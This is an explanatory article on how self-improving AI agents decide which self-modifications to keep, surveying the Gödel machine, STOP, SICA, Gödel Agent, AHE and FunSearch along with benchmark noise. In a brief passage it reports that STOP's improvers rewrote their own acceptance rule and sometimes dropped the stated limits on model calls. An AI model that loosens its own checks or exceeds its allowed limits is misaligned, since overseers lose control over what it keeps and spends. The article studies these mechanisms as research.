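# How Self-Improving AI Agents Decide Which of Their Own Changes to Keep

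## What an acceptance rule decides

A self-improving AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that changes its own workings and then runs in the changed form. The idea is older than language models. I. J. Good wrote in 1966 about machines that could design more capable successors, and in the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb for solving problems. Every such program needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), EURISKO relied largely on its user to read the output and prune the rules that led nowhere.

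Earlier self-modifying programs had to search through low-level code or raw network weights for a change worth trying. Since 2023, language models have made such changes easier to find, because they can suggest sensible ones in ordinary code or plain English. Deciding which changes to keep is still hard, and the procedure for doing so is called the acceptance rule.

Ren and colleagues split a modern agent into the language model and everything around it: the prompts, the memory, the tools, and the control code that determines what happens when. Engineers call this second part the scaffold or the harness. Most of the systems described below freeze the model, meaning that they leave its weights as the developer shipped them, and change only the harness. Retraining a model is expensive, whereas editing a prompt or a Python file takes minutes and is easy to undo by restoring the old file. Freezing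 the model also makes results easier to interpret, because any change in the score comes from either the harness or luck.

### The loop

A run starts with one version of the agent, often a simple one, such as a model that can execute shell commands and edit files. The proposer, usually a language model with access to the agent's code and to logs of tasks the agent failed, suggests a change, for example a tool that shows part of a file instead of all of it, or an instruction to try a failed task again. The system applies the change to produce the candidate. An evaluator then runs the candidate on tasks whose answers a computer can check and returns a score, typically the share of tasks solved.

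Next, the acceptance rule determines whether the system keeps or discards the candidate. The rule may compare the candidate's score with that of the incumbent, the version in use when the proposer made its suggestion, or it may require only that the candidate still runs. The system then picks a stored version as the starting point for the next round, and the loop repeats, commonly for dozens of rounds.

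### Admission, parent selection and promotion

"Keeping" a change can mean several things, which people often confuse. Admission is the decision to store a candidate. Parent selection is the choice of which stored version to modify next. Promotion is the decision to use a version outside the search, as the finished agent.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Version A, the starting agent, solves 10 of the 50 tasks on a test (20%). The proposer rebuilds A's file-editing tool, producing version B, which solves 9 (18%). A further change that relies on the new tool turns B into version C, which solves 15 (30%). No single change to A produces C directly.

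A system that keeps a candidate only when its score rises will discard B, so it never produces C. This rule, called greedy acceptance, leaves the agent at 20% here.

Suppose the system instead stores any version that still runs. B then enters the archive, but this affects later rounds only if the system can select B as a parent. If it always selects the top scorer, every new round starts from A and B is never used. If it draws parents with probability proportional to their scores, it selects B with probability 18/38, nearly as often as A, and the proposer eventually makes the change that yields C.

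The developer can still be as strict as they like about promotion. They can release C without ever releasing B, and can require C to first beat A on tasks that were not used in the search. Such a system can store changes freely while being strict about which ones it releases. Other systems do the opposite, accepting only changes that raise the score and immediately installing each accepted version as the live agent. Their acceptance rule is nominally stricter, but their mistakes reach users sooner.

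A worthless version in an archive takes up disk space and perhaps wastes a few rounds. In production it does worse work for whoever relies on it, so it makes sense to require more evidence before promoting a version there. Published research often stops before that step. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that stores every variant still able to edit code, but they did not deploy any of the discovered agents in real development work. Their only form of promotion was reporting the best scorer.

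### The Gödel machine: change only on proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. This is one of the strictest acceptance rules proposed.

The machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program and, alongside it, a proof searcher. The searcher generates pairs consisting of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof about it. The proof has to end in a statement of one particular form, the target theorem:

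$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=1), Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=0), Env(t_1)]$$

Here $s(t_1)$ is the complete state of the machine at a moment $t_1$, and $Env(t_1)$ is the state of its surroundings. The switchbit is a bit that determines whether the machine switches to the rewrite (1) or keeps running its present code (0). The sign $\oplus$ means the same state with the switchbit set to the given value. The function $u$ is utility, for instance the expected sum of all rewards over the rest of the machine's life. The condition is that switching must have higher expected utility than not switching.

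The rule weighs one rewrite at a time, but it isn't greedy, because "not switching" includes everything the machine might do if it waited, such as finding a better rewrite an hour later. A rewrite passes only if it beats continuing to search. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite made this way is globally optimal for the chosen utility function, assuming the machine's axioms are consistent. Because $u$ counts reward over the whole remaining lifetime, a step that lowers reward at first can still pass if the proof covers the later gain. Such a machine could in principle go from A to B in the example above without an archive. The running version is both the one in use and the one it modifies next, so a single proof settles admission, parent selection and promotion.

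A milder variant replaces $>$ with $\geq$, so the machine may change itself as soon as it can prove that the change will do no harm.

The machine must start with axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes its state, what resources actions use, which inputs count as reward, how the environment may respond, and what its own initial code is. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass over real improvements that it cannot prove. With limited time and memory, it must also pass over those whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber thinks the scheme is still useful, because a proof only has to establish which utility is larger, without computing either one. This is easy for some changes, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine, which will outweigh a negligible switching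 overhead almost whatever the exact figures are.

### Why language-model agents use tests instead

Most changes to a language-model agent are harder to prove beneficial than doubling a subroutine's speed. Proving that a coding agent would benefit from a tool that runs tests, for example, would take axioms that describe how its particular model will behave with the tool and which tasks it will meet. Nobody can derive the model's behavior from its billions of weights, so people find out by running it. Zhang and colleagues use a similar example and point out that a testing tool tuned for one setup may confuse an agent in another. They conclude that, without restrictive assumptions, formal proof of benefit is impossible in practice.

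Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe the obstacle more narrowly, as the lack of an adequate model of a complex learning system and of a proof about it. They argue that randomness is not itself a barrier, because the Gödel machine's formalism accommodates probabilistic models. That seems the better reading of Schmidhuber, who includes axioms for uncertainty and lets the environment follow an unknown probability distribution. One could write axioms for a language-model agent today, but they would be either too weak to prove anything interesting or very likely false.

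So the systems built since 2023 run each candidate change and score the results. They include the Self-Taught Optimizer, an early program that used a language model to improve its own improvement code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces proof with selection, as its name suggests. Wu and colleagues stay closer to the original idea of proof by requiring a statistical certificate for each change and capping the probability that a run ever accepts a change that brings no improvement.

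The target theorem compares whole futures, including a rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, while a test compares only current scores on a particular list of tasks. Inferring from those scores that the agent has become better at improving itself requires an extra assumption. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that better performance on coding benchmarks indicates better ability to self-modify, because self-modification is itself a coding task. This is reasonable, though fixing a bug in someone else's library differs from redesigning an agent. The assumption would have little support if the tests covered an unrelated skill.

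### Which code the changes can reach

In some systems, one program proposes improvements to another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Automated Design of Agentic Systems, or ADAS, in which a fixed "meta-agent" writes new agents, sees how they score and writes more. The new agents may improve, but the meta-agent doesn't change. In a self-editing system, the agent that solves the tasks also rewrites its own code, so if it changes its file editor, it will use the changed editor to make its next change.

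The harm from a false acceptance, meaning a kept change that doesn't improve anything, depends on whether the agent edits itself. With a fixed proposer, a bad program adds one more poor entry to the store, but the same proposer still makes the next suggestion. When the agent edits itself, a version that has become worse at editing may write the next change, and a version that can no longer edit files can't produce any successors. Real improvements also compound through this process, which is the appeal of self-editing.

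Self-improving systems also differ in how much of themselves they can rewrite. The Gödel machine can rewrite everything, including its proof searcher. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite the agent's own codebase, but not the code that determines which versions survive by maintaining the archive and selecting parents. Zhang and colleagues leave making that code editable to future work.

### Benchmarks, held-out tasks and noise

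A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with an automatic way to grade the answers. Two come up repeatedly in this field. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 human-checked problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent must fix the code so that it passes tests hidden from the agent (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Polyglot consists of 225 of the hardest exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust (Epoch AI, *Aider Polyglot*).

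Neither is a perfect measure, and SWE-bench Verified has become less reliable. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them, or roughly 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Every frontier model OpenAI probed could also reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The leaked answers probably matter less for an acceptance rule than for a ranking of models, because the incumbent and candidate run on the same frozen model and share whatever it has memorized. The faulty tests matter more because a real improvement may not raise the score on those tasks.

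Even with flawless tests, a system that tries many candidates on the same tasks and keeps the best scorer will tend to pick a version that suits those particular tasks or got lucky on them. The remedy is to score the winner on held-out tasks that played no part in the search. Zhang and colleagues offer a rough illustration. Their search on Polyglot scored agents on 50 randomly chosen tasks, and the best agent reached 38.0%. The same agent got 30.7% on the full benchmark, which is not a clean held-out set because it contains those 50 tasks. The starting agent, which no search had picked out, scored 14.0% on the 50 tasks and 14.2% on the full benchmark. The best agent's drop is in the direction one would expect from a selection effect, but it isn't proof of one, since a random draw of 50 tasks can easily be off by six points or so.

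Scores are also noisy, so the same agent gets different scores on the same tasks from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran two harnesses with three models ten times each on all of SWE-bench Verified, at two temperature settings. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each next word. At zero the output should in theory be the same every time, but it varied because parallel hardware, rounding and the batching of requests all introduce small differences. Two runs typically diverge within the first few percent of the text, and the difference grows until they take different approaches to the problem. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and the spread was no smaller at temperature zero.

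*WatchPoint* (2026) accidentally tested the same thing in web development. Two of its setups used the same coding model at temperature zero and differed only in a simulated user who stepped in after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have matched, yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. Flips in opposite directions partly cancel in the total score, so it changes much less, but a rule that compares individual tasks is exposed to every flip.

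Variation between runs can make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose a single run on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and a change that does nothing will show a gain of two points or more roughly one time in six. Averaging over repeated runs helps, but slowly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Nine runs of 500 tasks are 4,500 attempts for one candidate, and a search may go through dozens of candidates, so developers usually score them on a small subset instead.

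Scores on smaller subsets are noisier, and at 50 tasks the same 1.5 points become nearly 5. Versions A and B in the invented example differed by only one task out of 50, so a second run could well have put B ahead, and the greedy rule would have discarded B largely by chance. C's ten-point lead over A could also be noise. On these assumptions, if the two versions were equally good, C would still lead by at least that much about one time in fifteen.

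## Greedy acceptance in the Self-Taught Optimizer and later systems

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, was among the first programs to apply something like greedy acceptance to the scaffolding around a modern language model. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) printed its code, including the acceptance rule, in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. The rule is looser than strict greedy acceptance because it never checks whether the new version beats the old one.

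### How STOP improves its own improver

The central part of STOP is a short Python program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and tries to return a better one. An improver $I$ has three inputs: a utility function $u$ that scores any solution, the current solution $s$, and a language model $L$. Its output is a new solution

$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

that should score higher than $s$. If the task is to solve a certain kind of puzzle, $s$ might be a program that guesses at random, and $u$ the share of puzzles it gets right. The improver shows the language model the guessing program and the source code of the scoring function, asks for better programs, and scores what comes back.

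An improver is itself a piece of code, so it can take the place of $s$. This only requires a way to score improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility. It runs the improver on each task in a collection $D$ and averages the scores of the programs that the improver returns:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u(I(u, s, L))$$

One round of self-improvement is then

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

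The previous improver $I_{t-1}$ is both the program that does the improving and the program being improved. The process starts from a hand-written seed improver $I_0$, runs for a fixed number of rounds, and returns the last improver it made. The language model stays frozen throughout.

STOP uses the meta-utility, which measures how well an improver improves puzzle-solving programs, as a proxy for how well that improver improves improvers. The Darwin Gödel Machine later made a similar assumption, that coding benchmark scores indicate how well an agent can improve itself. The language model doesn't see the puzzles while it rewrites the improver, and its prompt describes the score only as an average over some set of tasks, so it can't write a solution to the puzzle and present it as an improver.

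Zelikman and colleagues also prove a bound on how far an average over $D$ can mislead. Suppose $D$ contains $n$ tasks drawn at random, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and improvers are at most $l$ characters long in an alphabet $\Sigma$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every such improver's measured average lies within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(l \ln|\Sigma| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

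of its true average, so picking the top scorer loses at most $2\epsilon$. The guarantee takes an enormous number of tasks. For improvers of 1,000 characters in a 100-symbol alphabet, getting $\epsilon$ down to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 460,000. The bound is this demanding because it covers every possible program of that length at once, whereas a round of STOP compares only a handful.

### The old version does not compete

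The seed improver asks the language model for several rewrites of $s$ at temperature 0.7, extracts the code from the replies, and ends like this:

```
best_solution = max(new_solutions, key=utility)
return best_solution
```

The list `new_solutions` contains only the fresh rewrites. The original solution isn't in it, so if every rewrite is worse than the original, the improver returns the least bad of them. When the improver is working on itself, STOP installs that worse version, because the outer loop accepts whatever comes back. Including the incumbent takes a small change:

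```
best_solution = max(new_solutions + [initial_solution], key=utility)
```

This takes one extra evaluation, and STOP's default budget already allows one more evaluation than the number of programs the model may propose. An earlier seed improver in the paper's appendix comes closer to doing this. It starts with the original as the best solution so far but gives it a score of 0 instead of its real score, so any rewrite that scores above 0 replaces it.

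How often this matters depends on how good the rewrites are. Suppose the improver asks for six, the maximum per call in one of the paper's configurations, and each independently has a 50% chance of being worse than the original. The chance that all six are worse is then under 2%. If each has a 90% chance of being worse, the chance that all six are worse is 53%. A strong model working on a crude program is probably closer to the first case, and a weak model, or any model working on a program that is already good, is closer to the second. Regressions should therefore become more common during a run as the program improves.

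*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, defines an agent as self-evolving only if comparisons with the agent before the update, under comparable conditions, support the claim that it improved. STOP's seed improver makes no such comparison inside the loop. Zelikman and colleagues make the comparison afterwards, by testing each round's improver on new puzzles.

### What STOP achieved

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. The solver receives strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. A few labels are wrong, and the solver must predict the labels of new strings. Random guessing scores 50%. Each utility score was the average accuracy on 20 such puzzles. $D$ contained five identical copies of the task, to average out some of the randomness in the model's replies.

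Across five independent runs with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, average performance on 50 unseen puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. The seed improver started at 61%. A revised edition of the paper, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2024), *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, adds as a baseline a greedy improver that never edits itself. It makes as many calls as it can, takes the best result, and repeats while its budget lasts. Over ten runs it scored 64.2%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. An improver that has rewritten itself therefore has to beat 64.2%, not just 61%, to show that self-editing helped.

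The evidence that the improvements were general is stronger. Zelikman and colleagues applied one of the better improvers from four rounds, unchanged, to five tasks it had never worked on. These included 3SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, and maxcut, which involves splitting a network into two groups so that the links between them have the greatest total weight.

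| Task | After the improved improver | After the seed improver | Difference (points) | Starting program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 75.1% | 21.2% | 53.9 | 0% |
| Parity without noise | 81.7% | 59.3% | 22.4 | 50.0% |
| Maxcut | 74.2% | 58.7% | 15.5 | 0% |
| String grid distance | 56.7% | 44.3% | 12.4 | 43.9% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 22.1% | 20.6% | 1.5 | 20.4% |

The improved improver did better on all five, though barely on quadratic assignment. This is a single improver, picked because it had done well, so the table is weak evidence of what a typical run produces. The improver requests rewrites at three temperatures and returns the best of them, still without comparing them to the incumbent.

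Weaker models did much worse. GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more in only 3 of its 25 runs (12%), and its average performance fell from round to round. In one of the two failures that Zelikman and colleagues describe, it sometimes wrote an improver that made random string replacements in the code, with a low probability of changing each line. These replacements did little harm to the short puzzle solvers on which STOP scored the improver, so the improver could score well, but they wrecked the much longer improver code in the next round.

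In other runs, most proposals made the puzzle solvers worse, so an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged got the best score. Installing such an improver effectively ends the run, because it returns itself unchanged each time it is asked to improve itself. Mixtral, an open-weight model, declined more gradually, partly because its changes were mostly harmless, such as better documentation.

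Even with GPT-4, a single run may not improve steadily. Zelikman and colleagues explain that a better improver of puzzle solvers may be worse at improving itself, and that the model's randomness makes the scores vary. Another reason is that STOP doesn't compare a new improver with the current one before replacing it. They contrast STOP with Schmidhuber's machine because any attempted improvement can make STOP worse and so lead to further decline.

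### STOP can edit its own acceptance rule

STOP rewrites its improver, including the line of code that picks the best solution, so each round uses the acceptance rule that the previous round left in place. The improver cannot change the meta-utility, the language model or the outer loop, although some rewrites did drop the stated limits on model calls. A lax selection rule can be adopted only if the improver containing it wins under the current rule, but it then decides which rewrite is kept in the next round.

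GPT-4 changed this code often. Its most common idea was beam search, which keeps the best few attempts at each step and expands each of them. It also often tried genetic algorithms, which mix and mutate a population of programs and keep the best. Many of these could not have worked, because they cut programs at random points and spliced the pieces together. Zelikman and colleagues note that STOP implemented all the strategies they describe but did not select all of them.

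One improver that GPT-4 wrote after ten rounds of STOP keeps the three best solutions. Unlike the seed, it scores the original program first and includes it among the three, so the program it returns never has a lower measured score than the original. Some of its other code doesn't do what it appears to. The improver writes its prompt once, from the original program, before the search begins, so the three stored solutions never go back to the model. They only set the score that new solutions must beat. Selecting improvers by total score alone can't distinguish code that helps from code that has no effect.

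GPT-4 also proposed simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution on purpose in order to escape a dead end. The code always accepts a better candidate. If a candidate's score is lower by $\Delta$, it accepts it with probability

$$p = e^{-\Delta / T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature that falls as the search proceeds. In GPT-4's version $T$ starts at 1.0 and drops by 40% each round. With scores between 0 and 1, a candidate that is ten points worse ($\Delta = 0.1$) gets in 90% of the time at first, and would still get in 46% of the time in the fifth round, the last that the code allows. That is close to accepting anything. The code also returns the last solution it accepted instead of the best one it saw, even though the variable that holds it has the name `best_solution`.

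### Building on the best agent so far

A parity puzzle takes a fraction of a second to score, whereas fixing a bug in a real codebase takes an agent minutes and costs money. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, works on tasks of the second kind, and its rule counts the expense. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, define the utility of an agent as

$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{p_{\text{cost}}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{p_{\text{time}}}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right)$$

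where $p_{\text{score}}$ is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, and the other two terms reward low cost and short running time. An agent that hits the 300-second limit on a problem loses half its utility there. The weights imply a rate of exchange: saving a minute per problem is worth as much as ten points of accuracy, and saving a dollar is worth five.

SICA scores each new agent on a set of benchmarks and stores it in an archive with its results, however bad they are. It then has the agent with the highest utility so far read through the archive, choose an improvement and implement it. Admission is therefore unconditional, but parent selection is completely greedy. Low-scoring agents, like version B in the earlier example, stay in the archive and can be read, but they never write the next change.

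Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA for 15 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the main model, at a cost of about $7,000. On a fixed random set of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 17% to 53% in round 14 and was 51% in round 15. It fell along the way, from 38% in round 4 to 30% in round 5 and from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13. The best agent on record makes each new edit, even if it isn't the most recent one, so a bad round wastes an evaluation without making later agents worse, a protection that STOP lacks.

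The agent with the highest utility isn't always the most accurate. The agent from round 12 solved 44% of SWE-bench tasks, against 53% for round 14, but it was cheaper and faster. A rough calculation from the published averages, which weights the four benchmarks equally and ignores the timeout penalty, gives round 12 a utility of about 0.67 and round 14 about 0.66. Whether the round 12 agent is the better choice depends on the developer's priorities, which the developer sets in advance through the utility weights.

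The 53% comes from a single run on the same tasks that guided the search, so it probably overstates how well the agent would do on new tasks, though hardly by enough to explain a 36-point rise. The paper's pseudocode returns the last agent, which the loop has created but not yet scored, instead of the best one in the archive. This is odd when the editing agent is chosen so carefully, and a developer would do better to take the top scorer.

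Greedy selection can help only if some change to the scaffold improves performance. In a second experiment, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, SICA improved little. The agent mostly passed each question to o3-mini, a reasoning model already strong on its own, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's chain of thought. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on evolving harnesses that reviews earlier systems, singles this out as a critical negative result.

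### Leaving the decision to the model

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes its name from Schmidhuber's machine but has almost the opposite acceptance rule. It lets a language model read its own code, run its current policy and get a score, replace its code, or start another round of improvement. The agent changes itself while running by overwriting functions in memory, a technique programmers call monkey patching.

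In the published pseudocode, the action that replaces the code runs no test first, and nothing compares the new code's score with the old code's. The model may request a score before or after an edit, and Yin and colleagues describe the agent as judging, at the end of each step, whether its logic has improved. That judgment is the acceptance rule, so its strictness depends on the model. The only mechanical safeguard is for crashes. If an operation raises an error, the agent stops the current sequence of actions and passes the error message to the next step.

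In a constrained setup with GPT-3.5, Gödel Agent scored 64.2% on MGSM, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages, while the search algorithm behind ADAS scored 53.4%. Gödel Agent led by 1.5 points on reading comprehension, and by 1.3 and 0.3 points on two tests of general and scientific knowledge, well within the margins of error of about three points. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, the agent replaced its language-model methods with an ordinary search algorithm and solved every puzzle.

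A model that looks at its own results and rewrites its code can evidently make progress on short tasks with clear answers, even without a formal test for accepting changes. The results don't show how often it kept a harmful edit, so a developer would have to work that out from the model's transcript.

### Checking each edit against its own prediction

By 2026, loops of this kind looked more like ordinary software maintenance, in which a programmer makes an edit, runs the tests, and keeps or reverts the change. Ren and colleagues trace the idea of undoing self-modifications to the success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which undid a learner's changes to itself as needed to enforce a long-term acceleration in reward.

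*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a written prediction to each edit. Its system, AHE, splits the harness into seven types of file, including the system prompt, the tools, long-term memory, and middleware, which is code that runs between the model and its tools. One agent attempts the benchmark tasks, a second reads the logs and writes up why attempts failed, and a third edits the files. The editing agent can't change the verifier, the logging or the model settings. For each edit, it records in a manifest the evidence of failure, the suspected cause, and the tasks the edit should fix or might break.

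After the next round of testing, AHE compares the tasks that each edit was supposed to fix, and those it put at risk, with the tasks whose results changed. It uses this comparison to evaluate each edit and reverts the ones that failed. Each edit is a separate commit in version control, so AHE can undo one without disturbing the others. AHE also saves the harness with the highest total score and returns it at the end.

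Even when a round lowers the total score, AHE removes only the edits that received a bad verdict and continues from what remains. The working harness can therefore be worse than the best one on record for a while. Promotion is greedy, but the search is a little less so. Read literally, the pseudocode saves the newly edited harness based on its predecessor's score, which is probably an indexing error.

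Lin and colleagues started from a harness with a single tool, a command shell, and ran ten rounds with GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The share of successful attempts rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, past the 71.9% of OpenAI's hand-built Codex harness. With two attempts per task, that is about 13 more successes in 178 attempts. The 77.0% is the best of ten rounds in a single campaign, measured on the same tasks that guided the editing. Tests on other tasks and models partly support the improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, which AHE had not used, the evolved harness scored 75.6% against 75.2% for the starting one, or two more tasks out of 500, while using 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2 with other models, it scored 2.3 to 10.1 points higher than the starting harness.

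The manifests also make it possible to measure how well the editing agent predicts the effects of its own changes. About a third of the tasks it expected to fix did get fixed, and it had named about half of all the tasks that got fixed, roughly five times what random guessing would achieve. It was much worse at predicting damage, flagging only 11.1% of the tasks that broke, about twice the random rate. This weakens the per-edit check, because a task that breaks without being on any edit's list is hard to trace to a particular edit. The total score still reflects the loss but doesn't identify its cause. Lin and colleagues attribute the dips in their score curve to the agent's failure to predict which tasks its edits would break.

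### The case for greedy rules, and their weaknesses

Greedy rules are reasonable when tests are expensive and a system can run only a few rounds, because they use every round to modify the most promising version. SICA ran 15 rounds for $7,000, and AHE ran ten in about 32 hours. Greedy rules are also simple because the designer only has to decide how to compute the score, whereas an archive needs a policy for choosing among dozens of parents.

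A greedy run is also easier to supervise because it has only one current version at a time, produced by a single sequence of accepted changes. A reviewer can read those changes in order, see what each was for, and restore an earlier version if a change looks bad. In AHE, each change comes with a stated reason and a predicted effect. A branching archive of a hundred agents has no single sequence to review, although a reviewer can still trace the ancestry of any one agent.

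Even searches that aren't greedy tend to end with a greedy choice. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) compares several ways of choosing which edit to a coding agent's scaffold to pursue. Every method then returns the version that solved the most tasks in a small set (48 or 64, depending on the benchmark), or the earliest such version if several tie. The version one method returned solved 85.1% of tasks held back from the search, compared with 81.2% for the original scaffold. The tie-break is sensible because ties are common with so few tasks, and it favors the version with fewer edits.

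A known weakness of greedy acceptance is that it is sensitive to noise in the scores. A lucky run can get a useless change accepted, and later changes must then beat its inflated score, which makes it harder for a real improvement to be accepted.

Local optima are harder to deal with. A search is at a local optimum when no single change raises the score but some combination of changes would. AHE partly illustrates the problem. When Lin and colleagues put the evolved components into the starting harness one at a time, the memory raised the score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3 and the middleware by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains sum to 11.1 points, but the full evolved harness gained only 7.3. The components interfere with each other, mostly by making the agent check its finished work several times. On the 30 hardest tasks, the memory alone reached 63.3%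 and the full harness only 53.3%.

Since 55 of the 89 tasks were of medium difficulty, changes that helped on those tasks could raise the total score even if they hurt performance on the hard ones. Recovering the hard-task performance would probably require removing several components that had each raised the total score when added, so the score would fall along the way. When a greedy run stops improving, an observer can't tell from that alone whether it has found the best harness available or only one that no single edit can improve.

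## Code-evolution systems that filter programs with automatic evaluators

Code-evolution systems archive many different programs in a database, which gives them a better chance of escaping a local optimum than building only on the best program would. They run the usual loop of proposing, scoring and storing changes, but the program they rewrite usually solves an outside problem, such as packing circles into a square, so a bad version can't damage the proposer. Many of these problems also have exact evaluators, whose results don't depend on luck.

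### FunSearch stores everything that runs

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, which Google DeepMind built around a frozen language model called Codey. FunSearch's best-known result is a large cap set drawn from the 6,561 eight-digit strings whose digits are all 0, 1 or 2. Three different strings form a line if their digits sum to a multiple of three in every position, and a cap set is a collection of strings that contains no line. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only for strings of up to six digits.

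FunSearch prompts the model to write a short function that gives each string a priority, rather than to write a cap set directly. A hand-written skeleton starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the highest-priority string that doesn't complete a line. The result is a valid cap set whatever the function does, and FunSearch uses the set's size as the function's score.

FunSearch runs each new function under fixed limits, which the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) lists as 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory for cap sets, with more of both for some other problems. It discards any program that crashes, exceeds a limit or returns invalid output. It stores all the others, however low they score, and leaves the rest of the filtering to parent selection.

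FunSearch's database has 10 islands, separate populations that all start from the same initial program. To build a prompt, FunSearch picks an island at random, draws two programs from it, sorts them from worse to better, and asks the model to write the next one in the series. It samples four programs per prompt and stores the valid ones on the same island.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs into clusters by signature, the list of scores that a program gets on the different test inputs. Two functions that find equally large sets for every string length belong to the same cluster, even if their code looks nothing alike. A hundred variations on one idea therefore don't crowd out everything else. FunSearch draws cluster $i$ with probability

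$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad T = T_0\left(1 - \frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the cluster's score and $n$ is the number of programs on the island. The temperature $T$ starts at $T_0 = 0.1$, falls steadily towards zero as the island collects $N = 30{,}000$ programs, and then jumps back to 0.1. From the chosen cluster FunSearch draws a program, favoring shorter ones.

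These settings make the choice nearly greedy. If the score is the raw size of a cap set, a cluster ahead by a single string is at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen. Version B from the invented example earlier, one task behind version A, would almost never become a parent on an island that also held A, but it could easily become one on an island that held nothing better. The protection for stepping stones therefore comes mainly from the islands, and much less from keeping low scorers in the database.

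That protection is temporary. Every four hours FunSearch wipes the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare the islands to several small experiments running in parallel, with more time given to the promising ones. In a run of two million programs over two days, each island receives roughly 17,000 programs between resets, so a weak line of programs gets a fair number of attempts before FunSearch deletes it.

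### What FunSearch found, and which parts mattered

FunSearch found an eight-dimensional cap set of 512 strings, larger than any previously known in that dimension, in 4 of 140 runs. It was more reliable at finding admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. All 15 of those runs improved the known lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with string length.

The supplement reports tests of the system with parts removed. Each variant had five runs to find a particular admissible set of 3,003 vectors. The full method found the complete set in two runs, and a version that put one program in each prompt instead of two found it in one. The versions with a single island, with no evolution (every prompt contained only the initial program) or with no skeleton never found it.

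Five runs of each version are too few to settle how much the islands help. If the full method and the single-island version were equally good and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would come from the full method 22% of the time by chance. The full method also found larger sets on average, which is a little more evidence that the islands help. A separate test replaced the language model with random edits to the code. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 vectors short of the target, so selection and a good skeleton made much of the progress without a language model but were not enough to reach the target.

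According to the supplement, a two-million-program run costs $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent per program, so there is little reason to be selective about which programs to admit.

### AlphaEvolve's evaluator and database

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch, also from Google DeepMind. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed a test that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines and spend on the order of 100 compute-hours testing one candidate. It generates most candidates with Gemini 2.0 Flash and occasionally uses Gemini 2.0 Pro for better ideas. Because these models are stronger than FunSearch's, it needs thousands of candidates instead of millions. Testing 5,000 candidates for 100 hours each would still take half a million compute-hours, so AlphaEvolve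 needs to reject most of them early.

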